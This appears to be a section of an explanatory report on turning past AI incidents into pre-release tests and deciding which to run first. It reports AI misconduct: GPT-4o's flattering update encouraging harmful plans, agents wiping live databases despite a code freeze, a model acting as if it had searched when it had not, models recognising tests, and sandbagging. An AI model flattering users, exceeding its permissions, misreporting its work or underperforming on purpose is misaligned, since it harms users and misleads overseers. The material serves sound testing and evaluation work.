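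Finally, the tester should repeat the tasks with the safeguards that customers will have. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It works asynchronously, so a fast deletion could finish before the monitor responds, and OpenAI advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A tester can measure how many records the agent deletes before the monitor stops it, and check whether the person approving a deletion reads the request first.

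## Turning an incident into a test

Several of the agent tests described above copy something that went wrong in real life, such as the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored. Testers can convert almost any incident into a test in seven steps:

1. Establish what happened, from the most detailed source available.
2. Identify the failure mode.
3. Strip out details that had no bearing on the failure.
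4. Vary the conditions that might matter.
5. Define a pass before running anything.
6. Run the test on the old and new versions of the system.
7. Keep it as a regression test and rerun it on every later version.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is a good case to work through because the company published an unusually full account of its own test results.

### The flattering update

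OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

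By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users, so they didn't cover flattery |
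| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and overruled the expert testers. It later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. A company can prevent that by writing down testers' objections and making a named person answer them.

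The user trial was misleading because people often enjoy flattery, so the failure probably improved the score. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a broader problem in which a system fails while every measurement in use looks normal. It counts 53% of 36 public incidents as failures of this kind, but one researcher chose and classified the cases, so the share is only a rough guide.

OpenAI could have used existing tests for sycophancy, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces to work by Perez and colleagues in 2023 and Sharma and colleagues in 2024. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of its release process.

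### Working through the steps

Turning an incident into a test requires establishing what happened. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI did not publish an experiment confirming this explanation, so a tester can treat it only as probable.

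Checking the facts of an incident before turning it into a test is worth the effort. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

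**Identifying the failure mode.** The failure mode in this incident was that the model agreed with or praised users when an honest answer would have done neither. The harm might be a worsening illness, and the cause was probably the mix of training rewards. A test should target the failure mode, because a different mix of rewards could also produce a model that flatters users.

A test should leave out the incident's accidental details, which in the eating disorder case are the illness and the wording. It should keep the part where somebody describes a harmful plan and asks for approval. If the test mentioned only hunger, a model could pass it and still congratulate people on stopping their heart medication.

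A matched control helps show whether the tester has kept the right detail. Wang and colleagues build two copies of each incident that differ only in the suspected cause. In their version of the Replit deletion, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the software's tests wipes the live database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models destroyed the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of 15 control sessions, which supports the shared database as the cause. For flattery, the control could be a user who asks for approval in the same tone but has a sensible plan.

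A test should cover different topics, levels of confidence and lengths of conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight recent models, found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a test with one message per conversation would miss most of them. Testers should also test ChatGPT with its memory feature on and with it off, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made flattery worse.

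How people access a model can also affect its behavior. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four companies' chat products with the same models accessed directly by software. Testers should therefore use the finished product, with all of its changes combined.

The test needs a definition of a pass, because existing tests measure different things. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a test that challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and counts how often the model backs down. A model could pass that test and still encourage someone's anger. Another test presents a quarrel twice, once from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong must be flattering at least one of them, so the tester doesn't need a second model to judge the tone.

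A test for sycophancy also has to require the model to support users who deserve it. Otherwise, a developer could count a change as a success even if it made the model withhold deserved support. In FIGS, telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first cut its rate of sycophantic failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failure rate in cases where the user deserved validation from 5.5% to 41.8%. The failure rate in those cases rose for all eight models.

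Testers should run the test on both old and new versions of the model. The April update should fail. If it passes, the test can't detect the failure it was built for. A tester without access to the faulty version can instead tell a current model to flatter everyone and check that it fails.

Comparing a new version with the previous one is useful but not enough, because the previous one may have the same fault. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had problems with sycophancy. To pass, a new version should therefore stay within a fixed limit as well as do no worse than the previous one.

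*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a compact, frozen set of tests that covers core tasks and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or the underlying documents change. Testers compare the new answers with the old ones, looking for broken rules, such as a new factual error, rather than changes in wording, because the wording of a good answer can vary from run to run.

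OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In October 2025 it published results comparing ChatGPT's August model with its replacement on new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. These changes are sensible, but outsiders can't easily verify that OpenAI acts on testers' unease, because a release it blocks may never become public.

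### Evidence from rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that tests built from incidents can find failures in current systems. They used AI agents to turn reports of 96 incidents into 108 tests, at $3.28 each. Ordinary code, rather than another model, checked whether harm had occurred. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

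The five current models reproduced the reported harm in 57 of the 108 tests, or 53%, which is the relevant figure for someone about to release a new model. The headline figure of 89% is less informative because it also includes 23 tests in which only older or weaker models reproduced the harm, and 16 that worked only after the researchers had adjusted them, for example by allowing the agent more steps.

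The tests can also show whether a new version has improved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 tests it completed properly, while the five earlier models caused harm in 15% to 35% of sessions on the same tests. It avoided harm in five tests that at least four of the earlier models failed. A full run costs between $0.54 and $47 depending on the model, so developers can afford one before a release.

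OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that improving a model on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in use, but gives no figures. OpenAI also added monitoring and changed the training at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

### Would moderation tools have caught past failures?

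Developers can also use past incidents to test a safeguard. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents for RealHarm and kept 68 for which the public record included all or most of the harmful conversation. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, then ran both sets through ten moderation tools designed to flag unsafe messages and three general-purpose language models given the same task.

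| Tool | Failures caught, of 68 | False alarms, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The table gives false alarms as counts because RealHarm calculates its published "false positive rates" incorrectly, dividing false alarms by all of a tool's flags instead of by the 68 safe conversations. Correcting this raises LLM Guard's rate from 40% to 51%.

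Most of the specialised tools would have missed a large share of these failures. Many involved false information, which a tool can't detect without a source to check against. Others were breaches of a company's own rules, such as a chatbot promising a refund that the company doesn't offer.

The general-purpose models did much better, but they had the advantage of instructions listing the hazard categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had drawn from these same incidents. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected conversations, which may have made it less likely to flag them. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that the collection is too small to use as a quantitative benchmark. The results still show that a company shouldn't assume an off-the-shelf filter covers the failures in the incident databases.

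### Finding the incidents that matter

A team first has to find incidents that resemble its planned use. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) argues that searching by product name works badly, because a popular model will have many incidents from unrelated uses, while the most relevant incident may involve another company's model.

In a method from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software, a language model reads each incident report and writes what the system's purpose might have been before anything went wrong. It also reduces the customer's description of a planned use to a bare statement of purpose. The software then ranks the incidents by how closely their purposes match the planned use. Someone planning a tool that suggests code could find an incident in which a different tool reproduced unlicensed code.

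The idea is sensible, but Kornilova and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their software. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the AI Incident Database. Russo and colleagues' software, described earlier, was highly accurate, but it only had to match articles to known incidents. Trustible could test Kornilova and colleagues' software by asking experts to pick the relevant incidents for a sample of planned uses and counting how many it also finds. Until then, a team should treat its matches as suggestions and should not take the lack of a match as evidence of safety.

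### Predicted and observed failure rates

A test built from a past failure shows whether the failure can still happen, but it is much worse at showing how often it will. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found this at OpenAI by comparing two ways of predicting how ChatGPT's behaviour would change between successive GPT-5 models. One used difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other took a random sample of real conversations, removed users' identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply.

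The real rate of a failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The old failures predicted the direction correctly in seven of them, and the replayed conversations did so in 12. Four of the 13 cases show how the methods differ. The figures for real use and replay are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Harmful content and update | Real use | Unsafe replies to old failure prompts | Replayed conversations |
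|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 |

Three of the old prompts' six misses were on extremism. Every version had a perfect score there, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. A regression test that every version passes can't detect such changes.

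Replay has weaknesses too. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would have 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their test set-up and the real product. Across all 20 kinds of failure, replay was on average no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. It was more useful when failure rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

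The study is fairly convincing, even though OpenAI was testing its own method on its own products. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results, and they published the failures. The study also suggests that old failures are good for checking a repair, while ordinary conversations are better for estimating how common a failure will be.

### What a pass proves

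Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

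| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

After 3,000 clean trials, a product with ten million uses could still fail up to 10,000 times, though the true number may be zero. Whether 10,000 failures are acceptable depends on the harm. They might be tolerable if each is a clumsy compliment, but not if each is advice that encourages someone to starve.

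The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Running one prompt 3,000 times gives almost no information about how often other prompts fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model, or 100 answers to each prompt. If none of the 9,000 answers showed the failure, about 3% of other prompts of the same kind could still trigger it, because the test sampled only 90 prompts.

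If the person or software that marks the answers misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A developer who repairs a system after a failed test also needs new cases. A clean rerun of the same cases doesn't count towards *n*, because the developer has chosen a version that passes them.

Few teams can run three million trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller test to estimate the risk of rare failures. It measures each prompt's probability of causing a failure, because a prompt that produces a safe answer in one trial may still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one. The highest of these probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so the researchers extend the trend to a larger number. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts from 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the highest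 probability among 90,000.

A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but using it is better than treating a clean test as proof of safety. The study checked its forecasts against larger laboratory samples of the same kinds of prompts, not against what happened after a release. Real users may ask about things that no test prompt covers.

### Objections to testing from past incidents

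A developer can fit a system to the known cases without removing the underlying failure. A model trained on the eating disorder conversation might learn to be careful about food but still applaud other dangerous plans. To detect this, someone outside the development team can write new variants of the cases for each release and keep them from the developers. If the system does much better on the old cases than on the new ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the old ones. The drop in deserved support in FIGS is a related problem that new flattery cases alone would not reveal.

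Test items can also leak into training data, because news reports describe the incidents and Wang and colleagues have published their tests online. They gave three models the opening of each test, and the models identified the incident behind only 12 of the 108. Current models reproduced the harm in seven of those 12 and in about half of the others, so recognizing the incident didn't seem to prevent the harm. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a model may have learned from a report without being able to identify the incident. Testers can keep some cases private and change names, numbers and settings in the public ones.

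Models often recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently in the tests, but OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Testers can reduce the problem by placing an old failure inside a realistic conversation, since replayed conversations looked almost as natural to the model as real ones.

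Replay is easiest for companies that already have millions of conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data. An outside tester can therefore get a rough estimate for a general chatbot, but old chats would be a poor substitute for the records of a tool such as a medical scribe.

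The hardest objection to answer is that reports of agent failures seldom give the model's version, its instructions or the earlier conversation. Of the tests that Wang and colleagues at first failed to reproduce, 11 lacked a detail about the product, such as whether a chat window loads images automatically, which lets an attacker extract data. Eight of the 11 worked once the researchers added the detail.

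Two builders can also fill in the details missing from a report differently. When another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, harm occurred at similar overall rates in the two sets, but the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred for only six of the 11 incidents. A single test built from a press report is therefore weak evidence about that incident, especially if the system passes. A tester can build several plausible versions and see whether the result changes. A developer investigating its own product can build a better test if it kept the logs.

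## Deciding what to test first

The databases hold thousands of incidents, and no team can afford to turn them all into tests. The obvious approach is to start with the failures that appear most often. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Past incidents resemble those that the new system will cause.
2. The record reflects real harm.
3. A test before release can reproduce the failure.
4. Finding the failure will change the system or the decision to release it.

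If all four are true, testing effort should follow the record.

### Will the new system fail like the old ones?

AI changes so quickly that old incidents may be a poor guide to new ones. A tester who followed the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2022 would have focused on systems such as cars and facial recognition, and would have been unprepared for the rise of deepfakes.

Failure modes often outlast the products in which they first appear. Chatbots invented legal citations, and specialised legal research tools later did the same. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt past incidents and found that current models still reproduced the harm in about half of the tests, which is a high yield.

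Old incidents can also help when they only loosely resemble the system being tested. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes using its records as starting points for new test scenarios and its failure-type labels to find gaps in an existing set of tests. Neither use depends on the old failures recurring at the same rate.

### Does the record reflect real harm?

Incident counts don't measure failure rates, so the most common failure in a database may not be the most common in practice. Some harms would also be missing from a database even if reporting improved, because they never occur as separate events. CSET's examples are AI's energy use, how overreliance on AI affects education, and how AI companions affect human relationships.

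The alternatives to incident records have gaps too. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) notes that many lists of AI risks start from regulations or theory, and that critics think they miss failures that occur in real use. Kong's framework for testing children's safety draws on both experts and incidents. That seems better than relying on either alone, because a child protection worker may know of harms that never reach the press, and an incident may involve a failure that no expert expected.

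### The risks that developers document

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers warn about with the incidents in the AIID. Developers who share a model on Hugging Face can attach a model card, which describes the model and its limits. In July 2024 Hugging Face had 461,181 cards, but only 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The other 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times.

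Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort these mentions, and the 869 incidents then in the AIID, into the MIT taxonomy's seven domains.

| Risk domain | Developers' mentions | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
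| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 2% |

The two domains that developers mention most account for about half of the incidents, so their worries are reasonable. The biggest gap is in malicious use, which makes up 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions.

The share was also about 4% after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates, so the gap doesn't come from the many developers who copy their risk sections from other cards. The type of model probably explains some of it. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, and someone who builds a tool for sorting emails has no reason to warn about deepfakes.

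Rao and colleagues also conclude that researchers overlook malicious use. This is much less convincing, since malicious use accounts for 17% of the 967 risks they collected from researchers' frameworks. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of those risks but only 4% of incidents. Such harm builds up slowly and rarely makes a news story, so the gap doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it.

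A developer who tests only for the risks on its own model card will probably test too little for misuse. Many of the risk descriptions are also too vague to test. One video model's card describes a risk only as "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to fraud, sexual abuse or no harm at all. Rao and colleagues recommend that every documented risk include the situation in which harm might occur, and a tester needs the same detail to write a test.

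### Can a test reproduce the failure?

Good behaviour in a test is often weak evidence of good behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some benchmarks don't measure what they're meant to, and that models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. It adds that a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply if the user rephrases it in the past tense.

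Many tests also leave out the setting in which a model is used. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines AIR 2024, a benchmark based on the risks regulators care about. It covers more of those risks than older benchmarks, but it sends a model one message at a time and scores the reply, so it can't detect manipulation that builds up over a long conversation or harm that depends on how a company uses the answer.

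Developers have good reason to choose tests carefully, because some failures are much harder to reproduce before release than others. A tester can check a legal tool for invented citations in an afternoon, but a harm that requires thousands of users to interact may be impossible to reproduce. A trial with planted errors can include the human reviewer, and a field trial can include the setting where the system will be used. A test needs to reproduce only the failure, not the harm, so testers can check whether a car's software loses track of pedestrians without causing a crash.

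### Will anyone act on the result?

OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The developers Gao and colleagues studied often did too little about risks they knew of, and said their main difficulty was a lack of guidance from policies and regulations. According to CSET, developers are much less likely to pay for expensive checks, such as tests in real conditions, when the law doesn't require them.

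Outside pressure can lead companies to fix problems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an independent audit that published the error gaps in several companies' AI systems. The companies later narrowed those gaps.

As with an impact assessment, a team should also decide before the test which results would delay the release. If the people in charge won't agree to a delay whatever the result, the test is a waste of money.

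The four premises support a weaker conclusion than the original one. The incident record is a good source of failures to consider, but incident counts alone shouldn't determine which failures a team tests first. The team also has to estimate how much harm each failure would do and how much of that harm a test would prevent.

### A priority rule

One way to combine these estimates is

value of a test = exposure × harm rate × severity × chance of detection × chance that a fix works / cost

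The first three terms give the expected harm if nobody runs the test. Multiplying that by the two chances gives the harm the test should prevent, and dividing by the days of work the test takes gives the harm it should prevent per day of work.

Suppose a bank expects customers to use its new chatbot a million times. In failure A, the chatbot tells a customer that a fraudster's message is genuine, and the customer loses £1,000. In failure B, it gives wrong advice about a loan, and the customer loses £200. Severity is the loss in hundreds of pounds, and testing effort is in days of work. The numbers are invented.

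| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in incident databases | 60 | 6 |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Severity | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of detection | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a fix works | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost | 5 | 4 |
| **Score** | **2** | **20** |

Failure A would harm ten customers and cost them £10,000 in total. Testing for it would take five days and have a 10% chance of leading to a successful fix (0.2 × 0.5), so it would prevent £1,000 of losses on average, or £200 per day of work. Failure B would harm 100 customers and cost them £20,000 in total. Testing for it would take four days and prevent 40% of those losses, which is £8,000, or £2,000 per day of work.

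The bank should therefore test for failure B first, although failure A has ten times as many database entries. Journalists like stories about fraud, while someone who loses £200 on a loan may never realise that the chatbot was wrong.

### Varying the uncertain numbers

The harm rates are usually the least certain inputs. Mengesha and colleagues handle such uncertainty by giving each estimate a factor. With a factor of 3, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. Applying this method to both harm rates, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives these results:

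| Uncertainty factor | Score for A | Score for B | Chance that B deserves to go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 to 6 | 7 to 60 | Over 99% |
| 10 | 0.2 to 20 | 2 to 200 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.02 to 200 | 0.2 to 2,000 | 76% |

If an estimate could be off by a factor of 10 in either direction, the top of its range is 100 times the bottom, and Mengesha and colleagues would not give an estimate with a wider range than that. Even with that much uncertainty, failure B should very probably come first. The calculation treats the errors in the two rates as independent. If the bank has overestimated both rates by the same factor, the order doesn't change.

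Severity could change the order more easily. The two tests would tie if the average loss in failure A were £10,000 instead of £1,000. The average would reach that level if one customer in 50 lost £500,000. Testers should therefore look for rare, very large losses before settling on a typical figure.

Many harms have no price, but testers can still ask how bad a harm would have to be to change the order of testing. Failure A would go first if one case of it were more than 50 times as bad as one case of failure B. Most people would agree that a death is more than 50 times as bad as losing £200, even if they couldn't say how many times worse it is.

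A company may also count only the harm to itself. Allmendinger and colleagues examined companies' filings to investors, which covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news or to democracy. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. These filings don't show what Alphabet tests for, but a tester who took severity scores from them would give the Turkish sites' losses no weight.

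### Changing the order as results arrive

A tester can also update the harm rates during testing. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tried this with 824 recorded runs of an airline booking agent on 70 tasks. They scored each task from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. They then simulated testers who could do only 50 runs, and added up the scores of the runs that failed.

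| How the tester chose each run | Total score of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Every task in turn | 62 |
| Highest observed failure rate | 166 |
| Highest impact × observed failure rate | 205 |
| The researchers' method | 215 |
| Best possible | 250 |

The researchers' method also multiplies impact by failure rate, but it estimates the rate partly from similar tasks and sometimes tries tasks whose rate is uncertain. It found 3.5 times as much as testing every task in turn. The simple multiplication did almost as well, so a small team without a statistician can use that instead.

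However, the total counts the same fault every time it recurs. Fifty failures of one irreversible payment would get the maximum score of 250, although the tester would have learned most of what mattered from the first few. The method also used only 2.8% of its runs on tasks that had never failed in the recorded data, compared with 34% for testing every task in turn. No task had more than 17 recorded runs, and even 17 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. Testers should therefore move on once they have confirmed a failure, and keep some runs for severe failures they haven't yet seen.

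### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers ranked failures in a similar way long before they tested AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail, with the causes and effects of each. Traditionally, the team then ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three ranks to get a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000.

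The car industry uses FMEA widely. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from VDA QMC, the quality centre of Germany's car industry association, recommends starting from a "baseline" analysis that contains lessons from earlier products. A company releasing its first AI product has no such lessons of its own, but it can take some from the incident databases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. The failures it covers include miscalibration and hallucination, as well as organisational faults that the press rarely reports, such as unclear rules about who should deal with a problem.

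In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a high detection rank means that existing checks are likely to miss the failure, so it raises the priority. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a severity of 8 to one failure of a model that looks for tumours. Its detection rank is 10 because staff would probably not notice the error. Another failure has a severity of 5, and its detection rank is 3 because the output would look obviously wrong.

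This difference can reverse the order of the bank's two failures. Suppose its existing checks would nearly always miss failure A and usually catch failure B.

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Failure B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

FMEA puts failure A first because the bank has little protection against it, but the priority rule puts failure B first because the available test for failure A is poor. Together, these results suggest that the bank should run the test for failure B now and look for either a better test for failure A or another safeguard against it, such as a delay on large payments.

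The occurrence ranks in the table follow the medical scale, which runs from "under 0.01%" to "over 5%". Failure B is ten times as common as failure A, but its rank is only one step higher. That scale may suit a hospital department, but it is too coarse for a product with millions of uses, where 0.01% can mean hundreds of harmed people.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, objects that ranks show only order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but it isn't necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ranks produces a number with no clear meaning. For example, two car faults that each affect about one vehicle in three can have the same score:

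- a dangerous fault that strikes without warning, which engineers have a fairly good chance of catching during design: 10 × 9 × 4 = 360
- a flaw in the car's finish, which they can't catch during design: 4 × 9 × 10 = 360

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that a one-point increase in a rank changes the score proportionally more when the rank is low. Raising a rank from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%.

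The priority rule also multiplies its inputs, but they are numbers of uses, probabilities, pounds and days, which can be meaningfully multiplied. If a tester enters a severity rank from 1 to 10 instead of an amount of harm, Wheeler's objection applies.

Wheeler suggests ranking each property from 1 to 5 and writing the ranks as a three-digit code, with severity first. This keeps severe faults at the top, but it gives severity too much weight. A fault coded 511, which is very severe but very rare and easy to catch, would outrank one coded 455, which is nearly as severe, very common and almost impossible to catch.

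In June 2019, the US and German car industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low (AIAG, 2019). Teams look up the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's engineering standard *J1739* (2021) also introduced the method.

Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* explains that when a failure has high priority, the team must either improve the controls or write down why the current ones are acceptable. AI developers could usefully copy this rule, because they would then have to give a reason whenever they decide not to test for a serious failure.

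### Severe harm with no precedent

The priority rule needs a harm rate, which nobody can measure for a harm that has never happened. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that people who insist on evidence of past harm will systematically neglect the risk of such harms. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, which helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%, so the engineers should have given the warnings far more weight than the record.

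Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that there is no past data to calibrate predictions about the risk from human-level AI. That is a good objection to precise forecasts, but past incidents aren't the only kind of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also counts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing. Even someone who wants strong evidence before passing a strict law can support testing, because it is a way to get evidence.

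A team can partly avoid the guess by working out how likely the harm would have to be for the test to be worth running. Suppose a failure that has never happened would do £100 million of damage, a severity of 1,000,000 on the bank's scale. A test for it takes 50 days and has a 30% chance of detecting it, and a fix would work half the time. This test would score higher than the test for failure B if the chance of the failure happening during those million uses were above about 1 in 150. The team then only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

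The answer still depends on a guess about severity. If the damage were £10 million, the threshold would be 1 in 15. Anyone who imagines a bad enough disaster can make almost any test look worthwhile, and tests for such disasters would then displace all the others.

FMEA has a similar problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies a version of it to an AI system that learns to deceive the people who check its work. Severity is catastrophic, occurrence is low, and detection is extremely difficult by definition, so the failure gets an extreme score that justifies a lot of investment. But existing tests for this failure are less valuable because it is so hard to detect, and the money might do more good if spent on inventing a better test.

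It therefore seems better to reserve a fixed share of the testing budget for severe harms without precedent and rank those tests separately. The share should depend on what the system could do. A clinic buying appointment software needs to reserve almost nothing, while a company releasing a powerful agent that can write and run code needs to reserve a large share.

### Cheap tests first

Tests for severe harms can be expensive, so it makes sense to begin with simple ones. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) describes how regulators could do this under EU law, which bars them from imposing burdens out of proportion to the benefit.

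Their example is a model that might help criminals find unknown weaknesses in software. A cheap test called HonestCyberEval shows the model the code that contains a planted weakness. A model that clearly can't find it even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so testing can stop. If the model finds it, evaluators move on to BountyBench, which is more realistic, or to CyberGym, which has many more cases and seems to cost the most.

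This approach works only if the model performs as well as it can on the cheap test. If it deliberately does badly, known as sandbagging, evaluators would not go on to run the harder tests. Mougan and colleagues recommend testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. For a very capable model, that should include checking for sandbagging before accepting a poor result.

### Should testers concentrate on the most capable models?

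CSET would give less weight to capability when deciding what to test first, because recorded harm has so far been only weakly related to it. Many rules treat the computing power that went into a model as a sign of danger, and those rules would miss a simple algorithm that cuts disabled people's home care.

People who evaluate the most advanced models mainly worry about harms that weaker models can't cause. A database can't contain such a harm until a model is capable of it, so what failed in past incidents is a poor guide to these new harms. For example, earlier chatbots could not have carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so no tester could have found a similar incident in the 2022 records.

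The two positions are compatible, because some harms can require a capable system even if capability is a poor predictor of harm in general. CSET's finding is a good reason for hospitals, employers and public agencies to test simple systems thoroughly, but it does little to justify the developer of a leading model skipping tests for new abilities.

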